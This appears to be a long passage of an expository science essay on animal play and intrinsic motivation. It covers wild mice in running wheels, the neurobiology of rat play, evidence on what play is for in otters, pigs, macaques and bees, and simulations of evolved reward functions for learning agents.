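Caged mice will run in a wheel, often for long periods. Some researchers have dismissed this as a symptom of captivity and class it as a stereotypy, a repetitive, unvarying behaviour with no obvious goal, like a caged animal's pacing. If they are right, we can learn about bad housing from wheel running, but very little about motivation.

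Meijer and Robbers (2014), in *Wheel running in the wild*, tested this by putting running wheels where wild mice live, one in a green urban area and one in dunes closed to the public. Each wheel was 24 centimetres across and stood inside a cage-like frame that any animal up to the size of a rat could enter and leave. A tray of food attracted animals, and a night-vision camera recorded them.

In the first 24 months at the urban site, the researchers counted 1,011 cases of wheel movement, 734 of them by mice. In 20 months in the dunes, they counted 254, of which 232 were by mice. Shrews, rats, frogs and slugs also turned the wheels. Snails did too, but only haphazardly, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The slugs presumably weren't exercising. But mice, and some of the shrews, rats and frogs, got off the wheel and came back within minutes to run again, which is hard to explain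 as an accident.

In a fifth of cases a mouse ran for more than a minute, and the longest run lasted 18 minutes. The wild mice had a lower median speed than laboratory mice (1.3 kilometres an hour against 2.3) but a slightly higher top speed.

Food near the wheel might have encouraged the animals, so the researchers stopped providing it at the urban site for more than a year. They still recorded 62 runs by mice. In 36 of these, the mouse was so small that it must have been born too late to have found food there, so it could not have learned to associate the wheel with a meal. The share of visits that included running also rose by 42%.

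That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because visits fell sharply after the food was removed, and the animals that stopped coming were probably the ones that had come to eat. Their absence alone would raise the share of runners among the remaining visitors. Running by mice dropped from about 31 cases a month to about four. Food brought most of the mice to the wheel, but it did not make them run once they were there.

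Meijer and Robbers argue that wheel running doesn't fit the definition of a stereotypy, because researchers agree that stereotypies occur only in captivity, and free mice ran in wheels. They add that wild mice ran for about as long at a time as captive mice aged 200 days. This second argument is weaker, because most of the wild runners were juveniles, and juvenile laboratory mice ran for longer at a time than the wild ones. Captivity may well increase wheel running, but it can't be the only cause.

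The experiment doesn't show why mice run on wheels. The wheel might trigger a motive to travel or escape that evolved for other purposes and is never satisfied because the mouse never gets anywhere. Whatever the motive, a chance to run can itself act as a reward. Nishitani, Kokume and colleagues (2025), in *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running*, trained male mice to perform a task whose only reward was time on a wheel, and measured how hard each mouse worked for the wheel separately from how long it then ran. As the title indicates, the mice's motivation to run depended partly on dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum with a large role in motivation.

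### Play after deprivation

The play that researchers know best needs two animals. A young rat starts a game by trying to nuzzle the back of another rat's neck. The other may run away, turn and wrestle, or roll onto its back so that the first rat stands over it. Researchers call this position a pin, and the two rats often swap places. Achterberg and Vanderschuren (2023) point out in *The neurobiology of social play behaviour* that the rat usually rolls over actively, probably to make the game last longer.

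Young rats reliably play more after a few hours alone. In *The psychobiology of play*, Panksepp, Siviy and Normansell describe how experimenters use this to control play tightly. The experimenters separate two young rats for a while, put them together and count how often one pins the other. According to *Effects of Maternal Deprivation and Complex Housing on Rat Social Behavior*, the motivation to play peaks after about 24 hours alone. The length of the separation can reverse a result. In that study, males from complex housing played much less than males from standard cages after three hours alone, but more after 24.

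The urge to play builds up during time without play, as hunger does without food and as the monkeys' urge to see a flash of light did in the dark. Hull's theory would also require a tissue need, but no known substance in the body runs short when a rat has no playmate. A fixed reward function could still easily produce this pattern if it gave more reward for play the longer the rat had gone without it.

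But isolation takes away all company, not only play, so a lonely rat might play more simply because it wants contact. Drug experiments help separate the wish to play from the wish for contact. Achterberg and Vanderschuren report that morphine makes young rats play more, and that naloxone, which blocks the receptors morphine acts on, makes them play less. In most of the drug experiments they review, play changed but the time the rats spent sniffing each other did not. If the drugs were changing a general wish for company, sniffing should have changed too.

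Ikemoto and Panksepp, in *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, tested whether rats have to learn to like play by associating it with warmth, milk or safety in the nest. They isolated some rats at 15 days old and later put them together in pairs. These rats did no less rough-and-tumble play than rats that had grown up with company. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that domesticated rats begin play fights at about 17 days, so the isolated rats had probably never had one before they were paired. This is stronger evidence for a primary reward than the early curiosity of infant monkeys, because those monkeys had been looking around since birth.

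According to the same review, most of the evidence on rat play comes from domesticated animals. Observers have also reported play in wild rats, but rats of wild stock play less and with less body contact, so domestication may have made rats more playful.

### Playing for the chance to play

How much a rat plays is an uncertain guide to how much it values play. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* (2024) warns that watching animals gives only indirect signs that play is rewarding. A better test is to make rats work for the chance to play. Achterberg and Vanderschuren describe a test in which the number of responses required for a play session rises each time the rat earns a session, until the rat gives up. Naloxone made rats give up sooner. Rats also come to prefer a place where they have played, and naloxone prevented that preference from forming.

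Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, trained rats to press a lever that gave them 15 seconds with another rat. The experiment followed up earlier recordings in which dopamine in the accumbens jumped when the lever appeared and climbed gradually before the rat pressed it. The rats' time together may or may not have included play.

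In 2019, Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and colleagues in Berlin taught rats an elaborate game, hide-and-seek, using play instead of food as the reward. NeuroCure's *Rats play hide and seek* (2019) describes the rules. The experimenter puts the rat in a box. If the lid is shut, the experimenter hides, then opens the box by remote control, and the rat has to search. If the lid stays open, it is the rat's turn to hide. Each round ends with tickling and playful handling. According to Labroots' *Rats play hide-and-seek, and jump for joy when they win* (2019), there were six rats, all adolescents, and the room was 300 square feet.

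The rats learned quickly and played each role differently. They called out when they found the experimenter but kept very quiet when they were hiding. According to *The neurobiology of play*, a 2026 review, they also preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones when hiding, but not when seeking. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to particular events in the game, such as the lid closing.

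The experiment can't fully separate wanting to play from wanting the reward, because the reward was tickling, which is itself a kind of play. Brecht thinks the rats weren't playing only to get tickled, because a rat that the experimenter had found would often run off and hide again, which delayed the tickling. But the rats already knew the experimenter as someone who chased and tickled them, so running off may have led to more chasing. The experiment does show that play can sustain learning as complicated as anything rats usually do for food.

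### Play without a cortex

Rats can play without a cortex, the brain's outer layer. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the whole cortex from newborn rats and watched them play a few weeks later (*Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, 1994). Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as pairs of normal rats, and for less time. But their play was just as vigorous and looked normal in most respects, and they invited play as often as other rats did. When one of them played with a normal rat, pins were as frequent as in normal pairs.

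The researchers attributed the missing pins to poorer movement and a weaker sense of touch. A second operation supports the touch explanation. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes sensation from the skin, cut pinning by 65%. When they also numbed the skin on these rats' backs, pinning stopped altogether.

*The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* explains that rats without a cortex still use the full repertoire of play moves, and their play still rises and falls with age, but that rats need the prefrontal cortex to adjust their play to who the partner is and what the partner does. So the rats in Berlin may have used their prefrontal cortex to follow the rules of hide-and-seek, while the urge to play came from regions below the cortex.

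Siviy and Panksepp, in *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, studied the role of the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, in play. Damage to one part cut pinning by 33%, and damage to another cut it by 73%. More recent work points to the periaqueductal gray, a column of cells in the midbrain that also helps to control attack, escape and calls. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, injected four rats with a drug that suppressed activity in this region. The rats gave fewer of the high-pitched calls that usually accompany tickling and were less willing to chase the experimenter's hand. They could still call when tickled on the belly, so the drug had not made them mute.

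The researchers then recorded from 85 cells in five rats. Cells that fired strongly during both tickling and hand-chasing were mostly in the lateral columns, at the sides of the region. Because tickling involves a lot of touch and little movement, while chasing involves a lot of movement and no touch, a cell that responds to both is more likely to be related to play than to touch or movement alone.

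Fear suppressed these cells. When the experimenters tickled the rats on a raised platform under bright light, the rats called much less, and the cells' median firing rate fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes a second. Burghardt's definition of play requires the absence of stress, and here stress reduced the firing of individual cells. The drop also makes it unlikely that the cells just track arousal, which is high in a frightened rat.

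The last experiment used light to silence only the lateral columns while rats played with each other. The treated rats played less than control rats while the light was on, but there were only three of them. The overall statistical test fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.089), although a follow-up comparison passed it. The evidence is therefore weaker for the lateral columns than for the midbrain as a whole.

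Play also depends on brain regions outside the midbrain. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, published in April 2026, examined a connection between the accumbens and the ventral pallidum, another part of the reward system. Cells in the accumbens normally inhibit the pallidum, and this inhibition has to decrease for young rats to play at their usual level. This was true of both sexes, which matters because most earlier research on the brain and play used only males.

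Silencing a brain region can stop a rat from playing in at least two ways, by removing its desire to play or its ability to. Researchers can't tell which happened by counting pins, but they could by testing whether rats still press a lever for a playmate while the region is silenced.

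## What animal play is for

Young rats play without having learned that play leads to anything good. Evolution must have given them the motive to play, or at least failed to remove it, and biologists have argued about why for more than a century.

Most vertebrates play, even though play uses energy that a young animal could put into growing and time that it could spend feeding. Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, add that animals absorbed in play may fail to notice danger and can pick up infections. Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024) report in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* that unweaned wild orangutans spend about 15 to 45% of their time playing alone. Natural selection ought to reduce a habit like that unless something makes up for these disadvantages.

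### Six explanations and their predictions

Karl Groos argued in the 1890s that play is practice, because so many play movements look like hunting, fleeing or fighting. If he was right, animals that play more should become better at the skill they rehearse, and they should play before they need that skill. Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed a broader version in 2001, called training for the unexpected. They think animals deliberately put themselves off balance, and so learn to recover from a stumble or a fright while mistakes do little harm. If so, play should include awkward movements that practice of a specific skill would leave out, and it should help most in emergencies.

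Animals might also learn from play fights how strong they are compared with others. If so, frequent players should judge better when to give up a real fight. Or play might create social bonds, in which case animals that played together should later fight less and cooperate more.

The last two explanations don't require play to have any benefit. In Gordon Burghardt's surplus resource theory, young mammals play because their mothers' milk and protection leave them with spare time and energy. If so, play should increase when food is plentiful and decrease when it is scarce.

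Play could also be a by-product. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 against assuming that every trait exists because it is useful. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that form wherever round arches support a dome. Mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the idea to dolphins, which trap fish with nets of bubbles and may keep blowing bubbles when there are no fish. If play is a by-product, it should resemble something useful that the species does, but animals that play more should gain nothing from it.

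### Do playful animals do better?

The most direct test would be to stop some young animals from playing and see what they can't do as adults. This is difficult and ethically doubtful, because isolating an animal to stop it playing also deprives it of company. Tim Caro avoided the problem in 1980 by raising some kittens with toys and others without. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the two groups became equally successful hunters. So kittens don't seem to need toys to learn to hunt, but they may still need play, since a kitten without toys can still play by stalking its mother's tail.

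Lynda Sharpe compared wild meerkats that play-fought often with those that did so less. According to Allison and colleagues, the frequent players did not win more of their play fights. Neither the amount of play fighting nor success at it predicted which meerkats became dominant.

The evidence that play builds social bonds is no better. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes studies of wallabies, rats, meerkats and monkeys, none of which found a link between juvenile play and less aggression or more cohesion later. Bonding also can't explain why young orangutans play almost entirely alone, spending only 0.5 to 1.5% of their time in social play.

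Results from other species are more encouraging. Young Belding's ground squirrels that play-fought more had better motor skills. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of yellow-bellied marmots in which animals that were dominant in play tended to rank higher later in life. Robert and Johanna Fagen found that brown bear cubs that played more were more likely to survive.

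All three results are correlations. Sick and hungry animals play less, and they are also likely to be clumsier, rank lower and die sooner, so we should expect playful animals to do better even if play does nothing for them. Researchers can adjust for an animal's condition only as far as they can measure it. The marmots that won their play fights may have been stronger to begin with. This bias makes the meerkat result more informative, because the playful meerkats were presumably healthier and still did no better.

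Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, found that wild Assamese macaques that played more as infants gained motor skills faster but grew more slowly. Good health can't explain this combination, because it should make a monkey both more playful and faster-growing. Sex might explain part of it, since males played more than females and grew more slowly (Pod Academy, *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*). The word "drives" in the paper's title is also too strong for a study based on observations of wild monkeys. Even so, the study is some of the better evidence that play builds skill.

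### What pigs learn from play fights

Weller and colleagues tested whether play teaches animals to judge their rivals. They counted play fights in piglets before weaning, then paired unfamiliar pigs to fight at eight weeks. They compared 19 pairs in which both pigs had played a lot, averaging about 41 recorded play fights each, with 19 pairs in which both had played little, averaging about 13 each.

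The physical toll of a fight gives some indication of how pigs decide to give up. The researchers measured it by combining the fight's length, the scratches on both pigs and the changes in their blood sugar and lactate. If each pig goes only by its own strength, the loser fights until it reaches its limit, so the toll should be greater when the loser is heavier. If the pigs size each other up, a small pig facing a much bigger one should give up early, so the toll should be smaller when the winner is heavier.

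In the playful pairs, the toll of a fight rose with the loser's weight and, less steeply, with the winner's, as it should if each pig goes by its own strength. The researchers had expected these pigs to judge each other's strength. In the less playful pairs, fights took a smaller toll when the loser was heavier, which fits neither account. Winners were heavier than losers only in the playful pairs.

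Weller and colleagues conclude that play may have taught the pigs their own strength. This is plausible, but they proposed it after their prediction failed, so it needs a new test. Even if the playful pigs did know their own strength, their fights took no less of a toll on them than the other pigs' fights did. The piglets that played most may also have been dominant ones that had fed better. In an earlier study of pigs, females that play-fought more before weaning won more fights later, while males that did so won fewer, which no simple version of the practice theory predicts.

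### Otters that juggle stones

Allison and colleagues found no sign that stone juggling is practice for getting food out of shells. Their results on age and hunger are better evidence of why otters do it.

Researchers observed 44 Asian small-clawed otters, which eat shellfish, and six smooth-coated otters, which eat fish, at three British zoos and wildlife parks. They recorded what each animal was doing every three minutes, for about twelve hours in all. Among otters aged up to 11, the average life expectancy of a captive small-clawed otter, juggling fell by roughly a quarter with each year of age. This fits the practice theory, though most of the other explanations also allow for young animals playing more.

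The otters over 11 juggled much more than we would expect from the practice theory. Observers saw them juggle a median of 19.5 times, compared with 5 for the younger group. Elderly otters are often arthritic and have little left to practise for. Allison and colleagues suggest that these otters had time and energy to spare because they were no longer raising young, or that juggling might delay mental decline. But all of the old otters lived at the same wildlife park, so the park may be partly responsible.

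Footage from a den at Newquay Zoo gave some support to the idea that adults juggle more when they have spare time. Adults juggled in about 3% of the clips with pups present and 8% of the clips without them.

To measure hunger, the researchers counted an otter as full for two hours after a feed, about how long food takes to pass through it, and as hungry after that. They saw each otter juggle a median of 4.5 times when hungry and once when full. The difference was smaller in a model that adjusted for how often they observed the otters in each state. In that model, otters juggled about one and a half times as often when hungry.

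Otters juggle more when they are hungry, which is hard to reconcile with Burghardt's requirement that a playing animal be relaxed. Experimenters have found the opposite in other species. Meerkat pups played more and Japanese macaques handled stones more when people fed them, while hunger did not seem to matter in young mink. Perhaps the otters' juggling is misdirected feeding rather than play. It could also be a stereotypy, although the movements vary more than a stereotypy should.

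The otters may also have been juggling in anticipation of food rather than because of hunger. Otters in zoos know roughly when food is coming and often beg for it beforehand. In the den, they juggled in 4.4% of the clips when hungry and 4.6% when full. Hunger should affect juggling as much indoors as outdoors, so the extra juggling outdoors may have come from expecting a keeper to bring food. Individual otters could not be identified on camera, though, and a few may account for most of the indoor juggling. Allison and colleagues call for observations of wild otters, which would test whether juggling occurs outside captivity, as the wheels in the dunes did for running.

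The food puzzles are weaker evidence against the practice explanation than they look. Some smooth-coated otters broke a puzzle open, ignored the mince and kept playing with the empty container, so the test partly measured how much they wanted to eat. If every otter has learned enough by adulthood, the test also can't show whether juggling helps cubs. Frequent jugglers spent more time handling the puzzles, which fits the by-product explanation quite well. An otter with a strong urge to handle things will open more shells, and it may handle stones for the same reason.

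### Spare energy and by-products

The results of the feeding experiments on meerkats and macaques matched the surplus resource theory's predictions, but the practice theory predicts the same results. The benefits of practice come later, so a hungry animal should put it off until it has eaten.

The Assamese macaques are a better test of the surplus theory because play seems to have slowed their growth, and energy that a young monkey could have used to grow is hardly surplus. According to Pod Academy, the macaques also kept playing in seasons when food was short. They probably played less then, since *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, a later paper on the same group, associates less food with less play and slower growth. So food limits how much these monkeys play, but they don't wait until every other need is met. A defender of the surplus theory could reply that slightly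 slower growth may do a monkey no lasting harm.

The by-product explanation is harder to test, because any failure to find a benefit is consistent with it. Kunz and colleagues consider it unlikely because play is so common and has such large disadvantages. This argument isn't conclusive, since a by-product with disadvantages can persist if the trait that produces it has larger benefits. For example, an otter's juggling might come from an urge to handle objects that also helps it open shells. Selection could remove the juggling and keep the shell-opening only if some otters inherited one without the other.

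Burghardt's theory and the practice theory can both be true. Play may have started as a harmless use of spare energy, and natural selection may later have made it useful as practice.

### When costly practice is worth it

The practice theory has to explain why an animal should play when it could do the real thing. An animal that forages gets fed, and it probably learns more about foraging than one that plays at it. Mallpress and Špinka built a mathematical model to test whether play could still be the best choice under these assumptions.

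The model follows a young mammal from the time it can move about alone until it is sexually mature. At each of 200 steps, the animal chooses whether to spend its free time foraging, playing or resting. Its parents provide food for the first 50 steps. The animal has energy x and ability a. It succeeds if it survives to the end with at least 150 units of energy. In the first version, ability means skill at avoiding predators while foraging. The starting values are as follows.

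| Activity | Average change in energy per step | Chance of gaining a point of ability | Chance of being killed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | +1.5 | 0.8 | 0.005 for a beginner, falling to 0.0002 at full ability |
| Playing | −3 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Resting | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Play costs more energy than resting, brings in no food and teaches less than foraging. Its only advantage over foraging is safety.

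The method for finding the best choice is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards. Let U*(x, a, t) be the animal's chance of eventual success from a given state at step t, provided that it always chooses well from then on. Leaving out food from the parents, the value of playing now is

U_play = (1 − m)[s U*(x − c, a + 1, t + 1) + (1 − s) U*(x − c, a, t + 1)]

Here m is the chance that a predator kills the animal during play, s is the chance that the animal gains a point of ability, and c is the energy that play uses. The values of foraging and resting have the same form, and the animal picks whichever activity has the highest value.

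A rough calculation shows how play can improve survival. Suppose an animal starts with 100 units of energy and no ability, and has average luck. Its parents supply about 105 more units. If it never plays, it has to forage for about 58 steps to finish with 150 units. If it plays for the first 50 steps, it has to forage for about 98, because it must replace the energy it used. But the player starts foraging with 25 points of ability and gains more from the extra foraging, so its average risk per foraging step is about half that of an animal that never plays. Over the whole period, predators kill about 19% of the animals that play and 21% of those that don't.

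In the full solution, all surviving animals spend their free time playing for the first 50 steps, and most switch to foraging after weaning. With the same starting values, play remains worthwhile only if foraging is at least six times as dangerous as play for a beginner.

The gap of two or three percentage points is illustrative, not measured in any species, but if the real benefit were this small, biologists would have to follow several thousand animals to detect it reliably. The meerkat result rules out a large effect of play fighting on later success, but not a smaller one that natural selection could still favour.

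The results depend heavily on what play teaches. In a second version, meant for predators such as cats, ability raises the chance of catching prey. Play then appears only if beginners fail at least nine times in ten, and it stops almost completely at weaning. If play uses slightly more energy than in the table, or teaches slightly less, it drops below 5% of the animal's choices.

In a third version, ability improves the chance of mating, and only play can teach it. This might apply to rats, which forage alone and learn little about other rats by doing so. In this version, animals play throughout their youth, even if each step of play has only a 1% chance of teaching them anything. Mallpress and Špinka concede that this result is less surprising, since play is the only way to learn.

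The model doesn't require practice to be playful. An animal that repeated the same pounce a hundred times would fit the equations just as well. Mallpress and Špinka suggest that animals may vary their movements instead because prey dodges and the ground is uneven, so perfecting one movement may be less useful than experience of many clumsy ones. This explanation is close to training for the unexpected, but the model doesn't test it.

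### Bees with balls and flies on a carousel

Most research on play concerns mammals, but some insect behavior meets much of the definition. Researchers who had taught bumblebees to roll balls for a reward noticed that the bees also rolled balls without one on their way to food. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues investigated this with 45 bees in *Do bumble bees play?* (2022). An unobstructed path led from the nest to unlimited sugar water and pollen, with nine loose wooden balls on one side and nine balls stuck to the floor on the other.

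Over 18 days, the bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times, and one bee did it 117 times. After their first roll, they entered the area with loose balls about one and a half times as often as the other area. They never tried to feed from the balls or mate with them. They rolled the balls in all directions, so they probably weren't clearing the way.

Bees rolled balls most when they were three to seven days old. To check that this was due to age and not the balls' novelty, the researchers gave balls to bees of different ages at the same time. Bees three days old or younger at the start rolled 11 balls each on average, and those over ten days old rolled four.

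In a further experiment, 42 bees alternated between a yellow room and a blue room, only one of which contained balls. When the bees later chose between the two rooms, both now empty, they tended to choose the colour that had been paired with balls. Galpayage Dona and colleagues conclude that rolling balls is rewarding in itself. The test doesn't quite show this, because the other room had been empty, and the bees may have liked any room with objects in it. The preference for loose balls over fixed ones in the first experiment makes that less likely.

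The bee results give mixed support to the practice theory. Females rolled balls most just before they began to forage heavily, which is when practice at handling flowers should help. But they didn't get faster at rolling with experience. Males, which don't forage for the colony, rolled each ball for nearly three times as long as females did.

Claiming that the bees enjoy rolling balls goes a step further. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which bees responded more positively to an ambiguous signal after an unexpected reward, an effect that depended on dopamine. If these responses reflect moods, it is more plausible that bees feel pleasure, but nobody has shown that rolling balls produces such a mood.

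In 2025, Tilman Triphan, Clara Ferreira and Wolf Huetteroth described play-like behaviour in fruit flies given free access to a spinning platform. Some flies avoided the platform, but others returned repeatedly and stayed on it for long periods. The researchers suggest that being moved by an outside force helps a fly calibrate its sense of its own movement. The flies' behaviour fits the definition of play less well than the bees' does, because riding a spinning platform has no obvious serious version.

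### Useful on average

Play can be useful overall even if no single instance of it makes a difference. When a young gazelle leaps about with no predator near, any one leap will probably never decide whether it lives or dies. But gazelles that leap about when young may, on average, be slightly better at escaping predators, and if so, selection will favour the habit.

The gazelle's motive for leaping isn't that leaping is useless, and it almost certainly isn't to survive an attack next year. The gazelle could hardly have learned to play from the results, either. In Mallpress and Špinka's model, an animal that plays on step 10 may avoid a predator on step 80, but nothing that happens to it on step 80 indicates that the play was responsible. If play evolved because of a benefit like this, it had to become a primary reward, attractive in itself long before the benefit arrives.

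Play would feel just as attractive to an animal if it had no benefit. A bee that finds rolling balls rewarding should return to the room where it found them, whether the rolling prepares it to handle flowers or does nothing for it.

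## A simulated forager with an evolved reward function

Mallpress and Špinka's model shows when a young animal should play, but not what would motivate it to play. Singh and colleagues built a simulation that supplies a mechanism, in which the agent plays because its reward function makes play rewarding. They tested thousands of reward functions and kept the one whose agents did best over their whole lives. Nothing in the simulation breeds or mutates, so the reward function is "evolved" only in a loose sense.

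### The optimal reward function

In the simulation, fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, and the agent never learns from it directly. The agent learns step by step from a separate number, the reward.

Suppose we have one kind of learner, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. We give the learner a candidate r, put it in an environment picked at random, let it live out its life and record everything that happens as a history, h. The fitness function F turns this history into a score. We average the scores over many such lives, then do the same for the next candidate. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average:

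r* = argmax_r 𝔼[F(h)]

Here argmax_r means "the r that makes the rest as large as possible", and 𝔼 is the average over environments and over the chance events in each life.

One candidate rewards whatever adds to fitness, for example by giving 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. Because this fitness-based function is in the set, the optimal function can't do worse than it. If the optimal function does better, it must reward something besides fitness.

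Singh and colleagues expected that it would, because an agent can learn where the food is in its own surroundings, while selection can build in facts that hold in every environment, such as that food comes in boxes.

### Two boxes in a grid

The agent lives in a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two boxes stand in two of the grid's corners. Their positions vary between lives but stay fixed within each life. The agent can move, open a box or eat.

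A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step, and then it contains food again. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step. It is hungry the rest of the time.

The agent uses Q-learning, which Markowitz and colleagues used to model their mice. It starts with almost no preference between actions. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location.

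They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and the boxes always work as described. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps, and there is no food in the first 10,000. The agent can't earn any fitness during that half, which makes it a crude version of childhood.

In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best fitness-based one. These are the rewards that each function gives:

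| State of the agent and the boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
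| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best function gives the agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for getting a box half-open, whether or not it then eats. The fitness-based function gives the agent the same reward at that moment as at any other time it is hungry.

In the step condition, a half-open box acts as a reward even though its value is negative, because it brings −0.01 while every other hungry state brings −0.05. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. If we add 0.05 throughout, opening a box brings 0.04, a meal brings 0.55 or 0.35, and everything else brings 0.

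### Why the agent plays before there is food

With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward adds up to a return of about 100 times the reward per step. In the first half of the step condition, an agent that has the best reward function but never opens a box can expect a return of about −5. If it opens one every ten steps, its average reward rises to −0.046 and its return to about −4.6. It therefore learns to find and open the boxes, although they are empty. An agent with the fitness-based function can expect a return of −1 whatever it does, so it has no lasting reason to prefer opening boxes to walking into walls.

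When food appears at step 10,000, the agent with the best reward function has already learned how to reach and open both boxes, so it only has to learn to eat.

The best function also gives more reward for a meal when both boxes are open than when only one is. This favours running back and forth between them, which is the better strategy in most of the environments because the walk usually takes less time than waiting for a box to close. The fitness-based agent mostly stays near one box. Singh and colleagues chose the closing rate to make running between the boxes better, so the simulation shows that a reward function can capture such a fact, but not that the fact is common in nature.

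The small penalties for hunger also keep the agent trying new actions. Its estimates start near zero, so any action it has tried a few times soon looks worse than one it hasn't tried. Fitness-based functions that gave exactly zero for hunger did much worse, presumably because they lacked this effect.

Play matters more in the step condition, yet the reward for opening a box is smaller there relative to the reward for a meal. Perhaps a weak incentive is enough when the agent has 10,000 steps to learn from it.

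Whether the agent is playing is debatable. It opens boxes early and without eating, which fits Burghardt's third criterion. But his fifth requires the animal to be well fed, and the agent is hungry throughout its childhood. Hunger doesn't harm it in the simulation, though, so it is only loosely comparable to a starving animal.

The seven numbers in the reward function never change during the agent's life. The agent's behaviour changes halfway through because food appears and the agent learns about it. Somebody who watched only the first half would see the agent repeatedly opening empty boxes for no external reward, and might think no fixed reward function could explain this behaviour.

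### Too much play

Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often than agents with the best one, but they ate less because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box.

In a simplified example, suppose it takes eight steps to walk to the other box and open it, and a ninth to eat. If opening a box gives a reward of 1 and a meal gives 0.1, an agent that skips every meal earns 1/8, or 0.125, per step, while one that eats earns 1.1/9, or about 0.122. The agent therefore learns to leave the food, even though opening boxes is useful only because it leads to food. The reward for opening a box has to be large enough that the agent practises it, but small enough that the agent still eats.

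### A forager that can't see its food

In a second experiment, the agent is a bird in a 3 by 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same square. It plans using a model of the world that it learns from experience, but the model treats what the bird currently sees as the complete state of the world.

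Each reward function had two parts. One rewarded eating, and the other rewarded an action by 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action on the next step earns nothing, repeating it after two steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after a hundred earns 0.99.

A bird rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random. The first bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.989 to actions not taken recently and only 0.147 to eating, and a bird with it caught 408.7 worms. Its model was just as wrong, but the reward for actions not taken recently kept it moving systematically from corridor to corridor.

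This reward function is also fixed for life, though its output depends on what the bird has just been doing. The bird has to keep exploring for as long as it lives, whereas researchers want most exploration in reinforcement learning to end once the agent has learned the task.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

Rewarding fitness directly isn't the best way to maximize it, which seems odd. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the learner's limits. They returned to the bird in the corridors but let it see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away.

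A bird that can plan eight steps ahead always finds a route to the worm, so rewarding only eating is optimal. A bird that plans only three steps ahead often finds no reward in any of its plans and moves at random. If it also gets a reward for actions it hasn't taken recently, it searches systematically until a worm comes within range. With the right reward, some birds do as well as birds that can plan two steps further. Changing the reward doesn't help a bird that can't plan at all, because it acts at random under any reward function. The right reward therefore helps learners with intermediate limits most.

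A reward for novelty isn't always the best addition. In another of their experiments, the agent couldn't tell apart the two squares of a dark room. When rewarded only for food, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, though it had predicted it would come out on the other. The best reward function mainly penalised places where the agent's predictions kept failing. With that reward, the agent took the long way round and ate about six times as much as it did with the reward for food alone.

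Lifespan also limits what an agent can learn. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with a fitness-based reward could eventually learn the best behaviour if its environment stayed the same and it lived long enough, but the agents in the boxes experiment don't live that long. They also cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by aiming at descendants, but that a person without this understanding does better by also valuing food and sex for their own sake.

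The best reward function for a learner should therefore move closer to fitness as the learner's limits shrink. Sorg and colleagues only conjecture that the gap disappears completely for an unlimited agent, but the result for eight-step planning is consistent with that. However, this claim is only about which reward function would be best. If the bird whose reward function puts heavy weight on variety suddenly became a perfect planner, its reward function would stay the same, and it might pass up worms to vary its route.

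### A matter of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. We call a reward extrinsic when the rewarded behaviour leads fairly directly to reproductive success, as sex does, and intrinsic when it does so less directly, as childhood play does. Even sex only predicts reproductive success, so strictly speaking all primary rewards are intrinsic to some degree.

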